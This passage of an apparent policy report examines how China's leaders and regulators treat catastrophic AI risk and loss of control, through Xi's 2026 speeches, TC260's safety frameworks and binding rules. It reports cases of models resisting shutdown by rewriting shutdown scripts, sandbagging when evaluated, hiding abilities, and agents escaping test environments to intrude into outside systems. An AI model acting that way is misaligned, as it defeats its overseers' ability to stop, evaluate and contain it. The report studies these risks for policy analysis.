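- risk assessments and emergency response
- shared testing platforms whose results other countries would accept
- a global framework for sharing information about threats
- more research on interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their answers
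- ways to trace misuse
- safety guidelines for open-source developers

Most of these would help against misuse, and several would also help against loss of control. But the plan came out under the conference's name, not directly from the central government, and it names no agency to carry out the measures. Concordia AI could not tell how it would be implemented. MIRI cites it as a call from the foreign ministry, which gives it a little more official standing.

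### Xi in 2026: from related risks to loss of control

Xi's remarks on AI at home in 2026 came in the context of the 15th Five-Year Plan, the state's economic programme for 2026 to 2030. On 30 January he led a Politburo session on how China should build up future industries in those years. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, gave the lecture. The previous summer in Shanghai, he had warned that advanced AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two of the experts the Politburo invited within a year had therefore publicly raised catastrophic risks.

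Xi's own words, in the official summary, were much blander. He asked officials to "guard against related risks" and to keep regulation flexible as well as effective. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments by China specialists, that Xi had already sounded the alarm about loss of control at this session. The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the official summary, which CSIS translated, so her claim needs another source.

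On 8 July Xi told about 4,300 scientists and officials in Beijing that AI and other frontier technologies were developing faster and that their "double-edged sword" effect was increasingly apparent, according to the full Chinese text in Hubei Daily (2026). He called for clearer ethical standards, better assessment and monitoring of risks, early warning, emergency response and stronger protection for key sites and facilities. He also wanted China to gain more influence over international rules during the plan period.

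Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) took this as a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That reads a lot into a stock expression, which Yu had also used a year earlier. Ethics and safety came last of Xi's six points, after research capacity, industry, young scientists, spending and evaluation. The measures he listed suggest he was worried about misuse, sabotage and accidents, and he did not mention machines escaping control. Xinhua's English report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), leaves out the "double-edged sword" remark, but so does the short Chinese summary, which suggests that editors were saving space, not hiding the remark from foreigners. Xi was warning a domestic audience, which makes the remark more credible than a similar one at a summit.

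Nine days later, Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). He had sent only a congratulatory message to the first conference in 2018 (Jamestown Foundation, 2026). Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) describes his 2026 speech as his most extensive statement on AI so far.

Risk is the second of four points in the bilingual text of Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). Xi asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He wanted to "prevent abuses and malicious use" and said AI must be "always under human control". Near the end, he also called for measures against loss of control (失控, *shikong*). Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when Xi applied that term specifically to AI.

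The official English differs from the Chinese in ways that affect how cautious Xi appears.

| Chinese text | Official English | Closer translation |
|---|---|---|
| 坚持发展和安全并重 | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" | gives equal weight to development and *anquan* |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, secure and controllable" | *anquan*, reliable and controllable |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | the more promptly we must improve measures against loss of control |

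In the first row, the English sounds more cautious than the Chinese because it drops the idea that development counts equally. In the third row, the Chinese is more urgent. Xi begins the sentence with AI's rapid progress, and his point is that the faster AI progresses, the sooner safeguards are needed. English readers could easily miss that connection.

Even *shikong* is ambiguous. Arcesati thinks it probably refers to AI systems running amok, but she sees no clear sign that leaders worry about misalignment as Western safety researchers understand it. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that, in her reading, treats human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in the age of AI.

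Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" supports a more technical meaning. TC260 had used similar terms in its 2024 framework, where "inherent" risks arise from models and algorithms, data and AI systems rather than from how people apply them. Xi's term therefore probably covers faults in the models themselves, such as deception, but it would also include leaky data and ordinary bugs. Of all the leaders' statements on AI, this speech comes closest to describing loss of control in the sense used here, and it clearly refers to misuse. Xi also made an economic complaint, urging countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese objection to American restrictions.

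### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li proposed an international AI organisation in 2025, and China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on the eve of the 2026 conference. The Taiwanese broadcaster PTS (2026) reported that 29 countries signed up. The original proposal aimed to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap in access to AI between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance. Xi described it as an answer to the call of the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

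The promises he made alongside it were about access. China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, build AI application centres with regional blocs, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports his call for a "symphony of global cooperation". WAICO may yet take on safety work, but its founding is mainly evidence of economic and diplomatic ambition. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees it as a Chinese bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance, and wants to see more countries join before she believes it is gaining traction.

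### Warnings from the state security minister

In his essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, discussed technological risks together with foreign attempts to hold others back, and in September 2026 he called for an AI risk-control system. A security minister has good reason to worry about foreign spying, sabotage and subversion, so his warnings are best read as concerning misuse and state security unless he says otherwise. They still show that concern about AI extends beyond science officials and diplomats. According to Concordia AI, China's AI regulator also flagged loss of control and biological risks in September 2026.

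### What the leaders leave out

The full texts of Xi's two July 2026 speeches don't mention human extinction, superintelligence, AI that improves itself or AI-assisted biological weapons. Chinese experts discuss all of these. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council in 2023 that the risk of AI causing human extinction would always be present, and Andrew Yao has spoken of "existential risks". A Fudan University report produced for the conference where Xi spoke, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), refers in its title to risks in "the age of superintelligence".

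The warnings about extinction that MIRI quotes in its collection all come from scientists and scholars. MIRI would have had good reason to include one from a Chinese leader. Its absence suggests that warnings from leaders are rare or private, though it doesn't prove that no leader has ever given one.

The leaders may be silent about extinction because they think it far-fetched, as some Western scientists do, or because they see no gain in alarming the public about an industry they are trying to build up. Party language is also usually general, and a leader can ask for emergency plans without describing the emergency. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers a reason why even the general warnings were slow to come. She writes that decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low priority while Chinese models lagged, and that their language became stronger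 as the models approached the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

### The disbelief claim

This record contradicts the broad claim that China's leaders do not take severe AI risks seriously. The warnings come from Xi and members of the Politburo Standing Committee. Several of them addressed domestic audiences, and the government added AI to its emergency plan a year and a half before Xi spoke in Shanghai about loss of control. The leadership would have had little reason to do this if it considered AI risk a Western fantasy.

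A narrower claim, that the leaders do not expect AI to wipe out humanity or permanently take power from people, could still be true. Xi has asked for safeguards against loss of control but has not described how it might happen or how bad it could be. His July speeches are consistent with a belief that AI could cause a large but manageable disaster, or with a deeper fear that he chooses not to express. In neither case do they show him committing to slow Chinese AI development.

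## Does putting development first mean accepting catastrophic risk?

Chinese officials discuss AI under a doctrine called "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全), where "security" again translates *anquan*. The doctrine can seem to allow putting growth ahead of everything else, including protection against disaster.

In *Historical Experience of the Communist Party of China*, Shangguan traces the doctrine of balancing development and security to the founding of the People's Republic and describes that balance as a foundational task of Party rule. In a standard Party formula, security is the precondition of development and development is the guarantee of security. On this view, a country can't grow if it is unstable, or defend itself if it is poor or technologically dependent.

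China's official position gives development and security equal weight. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative asked countries to do this in 2023, and the foreign ministry was still using the formula in September 2026. But the formula has no rule for cases where the two goals conflict. Rebecca Arcesati, commenting in CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, describes the relationship between them as "at once reinforcing and competing" and sees it as a constant theme of Chinese policy debates.

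Some Chinese experts openly lean towards development. Gong Ke, who directs an institute for China's AI development strategy, told the business outlet Caixin in October 2026 that not developing is the greatest insecurity. He also said that development must go together with *anquan* (safety and security) and that engineers should build ethical rules into their designs. But he said nobody should halt progress by demanding absolute safety.

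That wording comes from an expert, not a government text, but the worry behind it is widespread. An article on China-US Focus, a website for commentary on US-China relations, argued that China and other developing countries fear being left behind and becoming the first victims of technological substitution. The security think tank's essay on the Third Plenum had also listed slower AI development as a danger to China.

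The slogan is an incomplete argument against slowing down because it compares developing AI with not developing it. A slowdown at the frontier would delay the most capable models, but a country could still use existing models in its factories and hospitals.

### The "AI Plus" programme

The State Council set targets for the development half of the doctrine in August 2025. Its "AI Plus" guidelines aim to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. They call for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The guidelines also list "security and controllability" as one of their four basic principles.

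The slogan was already in use in March 2024, when Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, explained it at the China Development Forum in Beijing. According to the forum's record, he talked about demonstration projects, smarter companies, industrial internet platforms and data centres. Arcesati concluded from his remarks and a cabinet readout that Beijing sees AI's greatest promise in upgrading manufacturing. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) finds that Beijing treats AI as infrastructure, with rapid deployment in ports, power grids and hospitals.

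AI Plus is therefore mostly a plan for using AI, and much of it could go ahead with existing models. Wide use has its own dangers, since a fault in a model that helps run a power grid could do great damage. But the plan doesn't depend on building systems that people can't control. It does indirectly help advance the most capable models, because more customers bring more revenue and computing capacity to the companies that train them.

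### The AI law

The State Council announced plans for an "AI Law" in 2023. The legislative plans of the National People's Congress later became vaguer, and by late 2025 AI Safety in China described a comprehensive law as still under consideration but no longer an urgent priority.

Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led one of two groups of legal scholars that have written model AI laws, which have no legal force. In a 2025 essay, he calls for a real law soon. He rejects "develop first, regulate later" for AI and considers the existing mixture of principles, sector rules and low-level regulations fragmented and badly enforced. He also cites scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. He proposes a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems, with strict conditions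 to prevent abuse. He admits that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether a comprehensive law is needed at all.

The CAC and other agencies already enforce binding rules on AI, so delaying the law did not leave AI unregulated. The delay matters more for extreme risks, because a ministry can't create new obligations without a basis in higher law, and an order to stop research in several industries would fall under several ministries' authority. The Party leadership could probably force a Chinese company to stop without a new statute, but China has no published procedure that specifies who decides, and on what evidence.

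In November 2025 an expert group of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed something similar for the whole world. Its report on AI governance, with contributions from about 40 Chinese and foreign specialists, called for emergency protocols that could suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of models. Official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, which suggests that the idea had not yet reached the leadership's agenda.

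### Beijing's answers to the call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, agreed. In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to deny China advanced chips and chip-making equipment.

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded on 14 September. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, translates him as warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, translated the first phrase as "spreading threat narratives", and reported that the question had also covered Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security. Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, likewise reported that the question mentioned the "grave danger"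 of a Chinese lead. So although Xinhua's wording sounds like a dismissal of AI risk, Guo may have been objecting to talk of a Chinese threat, or to alarm about both.

The next day a journalist asked him again about the calls for a slowdown, and also asked how China assesses the risks of AI. His answer, reported in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), closely followed Xi's July speech. He said AI's rapid development makes it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", but he did not offer to slow Chinese development. He also pointed to the third version of TC260's safety framework, which had come out on the day of his first statement.

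Other parts of the state were harsher. The commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony", as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). According to 14ymedio's *China acusa a EE UU de librar una "guerra fría"*, a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and objected in particular to the ban on chip sales, the campaign against distillation, and tighter security to prevent the theft of model weights. The editorial accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards.

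The editorial did not deny that AI could escape control. It argued that excluding China would "significantly increase" that risk, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). China Daily, another state newspaper, suspected the American executives of trying to slow China's advance and keep investors interested. It still wanted the United States and China to cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports.

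Chinese commentators also doubted that the Americans meant it. In Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would actually slow down and said each wanted the others to. OpenAI soon paused the training of its latest models after an agent got around its network restrictions. But it was responding to its own security failure, not joining the kind of voluntary, coordinated slowdown that Ma doubted. Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, opened *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026) with the pause and asked in the headline whether AI development needed to slow down.

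People in China could therefore discuss the question, though most published answers favoured continuing AI development. He Tao, an editor at the business outlet Yicai, wrote on 26 September that the warnings amounted to a call for a seat belt, not an emergency brake. He wanted mandatory oversight because he thought competing companies could no longer be trusted to regulate themselves.

### From the doctrine to a tolerance for catastrophe

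Someone who infers recklessness from this doctrine needs four premises:

1. When development and security conflict, Chinese policy favours development.
2. That preference extends to catastrophic risks as well as ordinary harms.
3. China's leaders believe that faster development makes a catastrophe more likely.
4. They could reduce the danger by slowing down, and have refused to.

If all four are true, the leaders are knowingly accepting a risk of catastrophe in exchange for growth.

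AI Plus and the postponed law support the claim that policy currently favours development, but this preference may not last. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that Chinese AI policy has alternated between control and growth since 2017. Officials loosen control when they think China is behind or the economy is weak, and tighten it when they feel more confident. This is what one would expect from ordinary economic policy, and it makes a period of loose regulation better evidence of officials' worries about growth than of their attitude to catastrophic risk.

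It is much less clear whether the preference for development extends to accepting catastrophic risk. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told the South China Morning Post in December 2026, according to the Russian news agency TASS, that development was the main thing and that fears alone did not justify limits that hold it back. But he made an exception for systems that can change their own goals or go beyond the limits their designers set, which are the systems most likely to cause a loss of control.

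Gao's exception would protect people only if someone noticed the dangerous ability in time, and a deceptive model might hide it. Amodei argues for slowing down partly to give developers more time to find such problems. So Gao's position could still be dangerous in practice, but his exception suggests that he is not indifferent to catastrophe.

The Global Times takes a simpler view that leaves less room for loss of control. Its editorial *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026) compares AI to nuclear power, which carries enormous risks that people manage through standards and cooperation. It also says that technology is neutral and that its risks depend on how people use it, which would mean a model could not be dangerous in itself. Five days earlier, Xi had spoken of "inherent" as well as "secondary" risks, so the editorial is a poor guide to official thinking on this point.

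The inference is weakest in assuming that those who put development first believe it makes a catastrophe more likely. In November 2025 CAICT published a scheme for ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It rated loss of control as very severe but unlikely in the near term, and gave it "medium-low" priority, while asking for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Data leaks from chatbots ranked higher, at medium priority, because they are likely and the technology is mature. Gong Ke gives another reason for calm, arguing that AI is an engineering system that people built, not a natural force beyond their control. He compares it to civil aviation, where strict safety requirements have not prevented innovation.

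The people who advise the government may therefore see the danger and still consider it distant. That can be a serious error, but it isn't the same as indifference. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths has the same expected toll as ten thousand certain deaths, so low likelihood alone doesn't justify low priority. Gong's comparison with aviation is also limited. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, and nobody could learn from a catastrophe that left no one in control. CAICT drew up its ranking before the AI incidents of summer 2026, so its view may have changed.

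The last premise, that Beijing has refused to reduce the danger, depends on what others offered it. The September proposal combined a slowdown with restrictions meant to hold China back. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by Stan, pointed out that Amodei accepted the need for eventual cooperation with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. A government that feared AI could still have rejected the proposal for these reasons.

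Of the four premises, only the first has reasonable support. The Chinese government favours growth for economic reasons, its advisers tend to regard catastrophe as remote, and it suspects that American calls for caution are a form of containment. Officials have also added AI to emergency plans and called for monitoring and warning systems, which indifference to catastrophic risk would not explain, even though it could explain the priority given to growth.

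### The same test for Washington

If putting development first showed that China tolerates catastrophic risk, it would show the same about the United States. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) notes that the tagline of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan was "Winning the Race". According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, the plan promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and Li Qiang gave his Shanghai speech on balancing development and risk only days after Trump unveiled it.

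| | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Declared aim | Equal weight for development and security | "Winning the Race" |
| The leader on loss of control | Xi calls for safeguards that keep up with AI's progress | Trump calls fears of an AI takeover "a hoax" |
| Answer to the call for a slowdown | State media call it a plan to contain China | Trump says critics may be playing into China's hands |
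| Comprehensive national AI law | None | None |

Trump made his "hoax" remark on 14 September, the day of Guo's first statement, in a call to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world", he said, according to Mint. The same day he dismissed the calls for a slowdown and said he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said a moratorium would cost America its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted to hold AI companies accountable for what they build but also stressed staying ahead.

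Public statements suggest that disbelief in catastrophic risk describes Trump better than Xi. Among companies, however, Altman and Musk endorsed a slowdown and OpenAI paused some of its training, whereas senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for slower development, according to Mint. American companies also helped create the race they now want to slow. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, addressed a full-page newspaper advertisement to Trump with the slogan "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

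The parallel with Washington means that a preference for development can't be treated as a distinctively Chinese sign of recklessness, though both governments could be taking unacceptable risks. Anyone who excuses Washington because it fears losing to a rival has to consider the same excuse for Beijing, which is further behind.

### The racing claim

The part of the racing claim about distrust of the United States is well founded, and the evidence for it is much stronger than for the other part. Ministries, state newspapers and academics all treated a proposal to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, and none of the official replies offered a Chinese slowdown in return. Johnson's argument against a moratorium is nearly the same as theirs, with the two countries reversed.

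The claim that China would press on regardless remains unproven. In September 2026 Beijing rejected a slowdown linked to tighter export controls, but it did not reject an agreement that would bind both countries equally and let each check the other's compliance. Only rejecting such an agreement would show that it prefers the race to safety. Guo's second statement and China Daily's call for cooperation leave room for such an agreement, although neither commits China to anything.

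If Beijing sees the danger but considers it remote, its policy could change quickly after a frightening accident or a convincing experiment. Until then, the effect is much the same as if China were racing, because Chinese developers have no instruction to slow down and their government has published no threshold at which it would order them to stop.

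## What do China's AI safety frameworks and rules require?

China publishes detailed guidance on AI risk and enforces a smaller body of binding rules. The guidance has become more specific about loss of control with each edition. The binding rules mostly deal with the content AI services provide to the public, and none of the main ones requires a company to test a model for catastrophic risk before releasing it.

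### Three editions in two years

TC260, the CAC's standards committee, publishes a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework each September during national cybersecurity week. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, dates version 1.0 to 9 September 2024. Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026.

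The CAC guided the work on 2.0, and the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, organised the drafting. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba, Huawei, leading research laboratories and universities in the acknowledgements. For 3.0, the committee brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's centre for data and technology, research institutes and companies, according to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). According to a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, 26 bodies took part. Companies therefore helped to write guidance that officials may later apply to them. They know the technology, but they also have a reason to keep out expensive requirements.

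Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework sorted risks into two classes, inherent risks (such as biased data or algorithms that nobody can explain) and application risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 2.0 added derivative risks, meaning wider effects on society and the environment such as lost jobs and energy demand. Geopolitechs' newsletter post *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts three classes in version 1.0, probably because that version listed some social and ethical effects under application risks.

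Version 3.0 keeps the three classes and gives separate headings to AI agents and to embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change in a CCTV interview republished by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said that since late 2025 large models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that an agent's actions in software can now have physical consequences.

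TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) defines risk broadly. Its inherent risks include "individual countries" using export controls to cut off chips, software and services. OhmyNews reports that the framework also lists ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity, and includes a principle that nobody should have to take sides. The word *anquan* ("safety" or "security") in the title covers all of this, so the number of risks in the framework is a poor measure of how much its drafters worry about catastrophe.

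### The wording on loss of control

A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, traces China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario to version 1.0. The table uses Reuters' English summary of versions 1.0 and 2.0 and a translation of the Chinese text of 3.0.

| Edition | How AI could escape control | Principle on control |
|---|---|---|
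| 1.0 (2024) | A future system might gather outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control | No separate principle |
| 2.0 (2025) | AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0 (2026) | To finish a task, a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, or even "actively deceive evaluators, hide its true abilities and refuse user instructions" | The same principle, with agents' loss of control named as a prominent risk |

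In 1.0 and 2.0 the committee described a future risk it could not rule out. The behaviour in the last row has already occurred, at least in tests, and 3.0 includes a text box of reported cases. Some models refused to stop after a shutdown order and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse. In another case, models exploited flaws in a test environment to break out, and intruded into real outside systems to improve their scores. That resembles the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, by OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment, although the box names no company.

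The committee lists these behaviours, along with false answers and weak safeguards, as faults in the models themselves, which makes them inherent risks in the sense Xi used in July 2026. In the preface, it goes further than Xi did in his July speeches. It writes that AI has begun to show a "self-accelerating" trend in which models improve themselves recursively, and that people must watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The principle on control closely follows Xi's speech and calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response so that AI "always remains under human control".

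*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of *shikong* (loss of control) for AI in Chinese literature. The glossary uses the term in two senses. In the first, a system does not run according to its rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to manage it. An office agent that deletes the wrong files is out of control only in the first sense, because its user can still switch it off.

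Version 3.0's principle on control puts agent misbehaviour first, and its overview of risks adds that AI might escape human control altogether. The committee also promises to "actively study" common norms for catastrophic AI risks and to act promptly on risks to human survival. Studying norms is a weak commitment, and the same paragraph on principles calls AI innovation and development the "first priority".

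Chinese experts had noticed the change a year earlier. In an official explainer of Framework 2.0, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it brought existential risks into policy considerations. Another interpretation, on the CAC's website, said the principle on control was meant to guard against threats to human survival and referred to a possible "AI breaking loose". These scholars advise the regulator and don't set its priorities, but the CAC chose to publish the warning in China.

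### Weapons and cyberattacks

Geopolitechs reports that version 1.0 already recognised that AI could give malicious people knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. Version 2.0 warned in more detail of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", and said extremists and terrorists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Sheehan and Singer say this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with both peaceful and military uses during training.

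The proposed remedy was to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. That would help with a model that answers from memory, but it would do much less about the retrieval problem described in the same document, because a model that can search the web could still find the material there.

According to OhmyNews, Framework 3.0 includes all the catastrophic dangers raised in the American debate. AI Safety in China reported that the CAC had flagged the biological risks shortly before the framework's release.

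On cyberattacks, 3.0 makes three points. AI lets people without technical skill launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. Defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples may stop working. And an agent with a legitimate goal may form the intention to attack on its own, which in severe cases could cause a large incident without warning. This last danger is also a loss of control, because nobody ordered the attack.

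The treatment of open-weight models has also changed. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks, including the worry that criminals could use them to train "malicious models". They found the remedy unsatisfying because it amounted to a call for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it. Version 3.0 describes the weaknesses of both closed and open models. Outsiders can't easily audit a closed model's safeguards, while anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, and its developer can't repair every copy.

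### From kill switches to agent identities

TC260 pairs most of these risks with a technical response. Against loss of control, Framework 2.0 proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and its principles call for a human control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. It also gives more than 30 instructions for different stages of a system's life. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, companies that deploy it should check outside tools for weaknesses, and operators should keep logs.

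An appendix to 3.0 deals only with agents, and OhmyNews compares it to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs. A human must approve high-risk operations. When operators retire an agent, they withdraw its credentials and shut down any processes still running. These controls are useful against ordinary agents, but the cases reported in 3.0 show their limit. A model that can rewrite a shutdown script can defeat a one-click switch, so the switch has to sit in a part of the system that the model cannot change.

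All this depends on testing. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CCTV that companies' own assessments, third-party checks and regulators' spot checks should work together. In the same report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needs routine professional testing of guardrails, as well as testing for hidden backdoors in open-source components and for data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data. Because Wang's centre helped to draft 3.0, his admission is good evidence that the recommended system does not yet exist in full.

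### The five risk grades

Version 2.0 introduced five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The top four correspond to the grades that Chinese law uses for public emergencies. Three factors set the grade:

- the application scenario, meaning what the system is used for
- the level of intelligence, meaning how capable it is
- the scale of application, meaning how widely people use it

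Version 3.0 keeps the same factors. Sheehan and Singer found the system in 2.0 rather high-level, and the committee wants each sector's regulators to adapt it. The scores in the table are therefore invented. Each factor runs from 1 (low) to 5 (extremely serious), and the last two columns show two ways of combining the scores.

| System | Scenario | Intelligence | Scale | Grade by average | Grade by highest factor |
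|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that drafts letters at a power company | 1 | 2 | 1 | Low (1.3) | Moderate |
| Agent that runs one province's grid without human approval | 5 | 3 | 3 | Major (3.7) | Extremely serious |
| Developer's most capable new model, still in internal testing | 1 | 5 | 1 | Moderate (2.3) | Extremely serious |

The grid agent gets a high grade under either method, but an average rates the unreleased model moderate because it has no users and no practical application. Yet some of the cases in 3.0 happened during evaluations, before or apart from any public use. Grading by application works well for identifying dangerous uses, but it will miss loss of control unless high capability alone is enough for a high grade.

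Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for classification and grading. Drafting it would require making the choice the table illustrates.

### Registration and pre-release tests

Companies in China face their clearest legal duties under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or spreads harmful falsehoods. Providers that find illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter.

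A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm. In practice, the developer of a public chatbot files its model with the CAC before launch. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

TC260 set out what the assessment should cover in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* of February 2024, the technical guidance that also mentioned long-term risks. A company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which fall into five groups:

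- content that violates core socialist values
- discrimination
- commercial wrongdoing, such as infringing intellectual property
- violations of other people's rights, such as privacy
- unreliable answers in services that need high accuracy, such as medical advice

Testers draw at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought not to answer and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. The scheme has been set out in a recommended national standard since November 2025.

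The list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A tester could include a question about making a pathogen under terrorism or illegal content, but nothing requires thorough testing of the model's knowledge of the subject. The pass mark is also unsuitable for testing such knowledge. If a chatbot gives 100 bad answers in 1,000 on discrimination, each does limited harm, but a single complete answer about a weapon could do serious harm.

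The measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A lab can therefore train and test a very capable model, and use it to write the lab's own code, without filing anything under these rules. Nearly all the public harms that the measures address begin after release, but an AI could escape control before then.

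The CAC enforces its content rules. In June 2025 it reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, in the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI. Sheehan and Singer describe control of politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary reasons.

### Newer laws and rules

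China has revised its Cybersecurity Law to include AI, effective January 2026. The new article supports research and infrastructure and calls for better ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. *AI Safety in China* treats the article mainly as a policy signal, because it puts no new binding obligations on developers and does not directly address specific dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. The revision also fits Beijing's habit of adding AI to existing laws while a comprehensive AI law remains undecided.

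On 22 September 2025, TC260 published guidelines to help providers classify, grade and respond to emergencies in generative AI services. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines do not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), a report by the consultancy Trivium China, notes that they cover AI-generated misinformation and cyberattacks, and its headline describes the whole document as a content control standard. Providers could adapt the reporting and containment procedures to a runaway agent, though the guidelines were not written for that emergency.

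The strictest new duties apply to AI companions. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reported on rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotion. The CAC's draft of December 2025 required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents ahead of that date. The rules thus led two of China's largest technology companies to withdraw a product feature. They serve a serious purpose, protecting users from emotional harm, but they are not aimed at preventing catastrophe.

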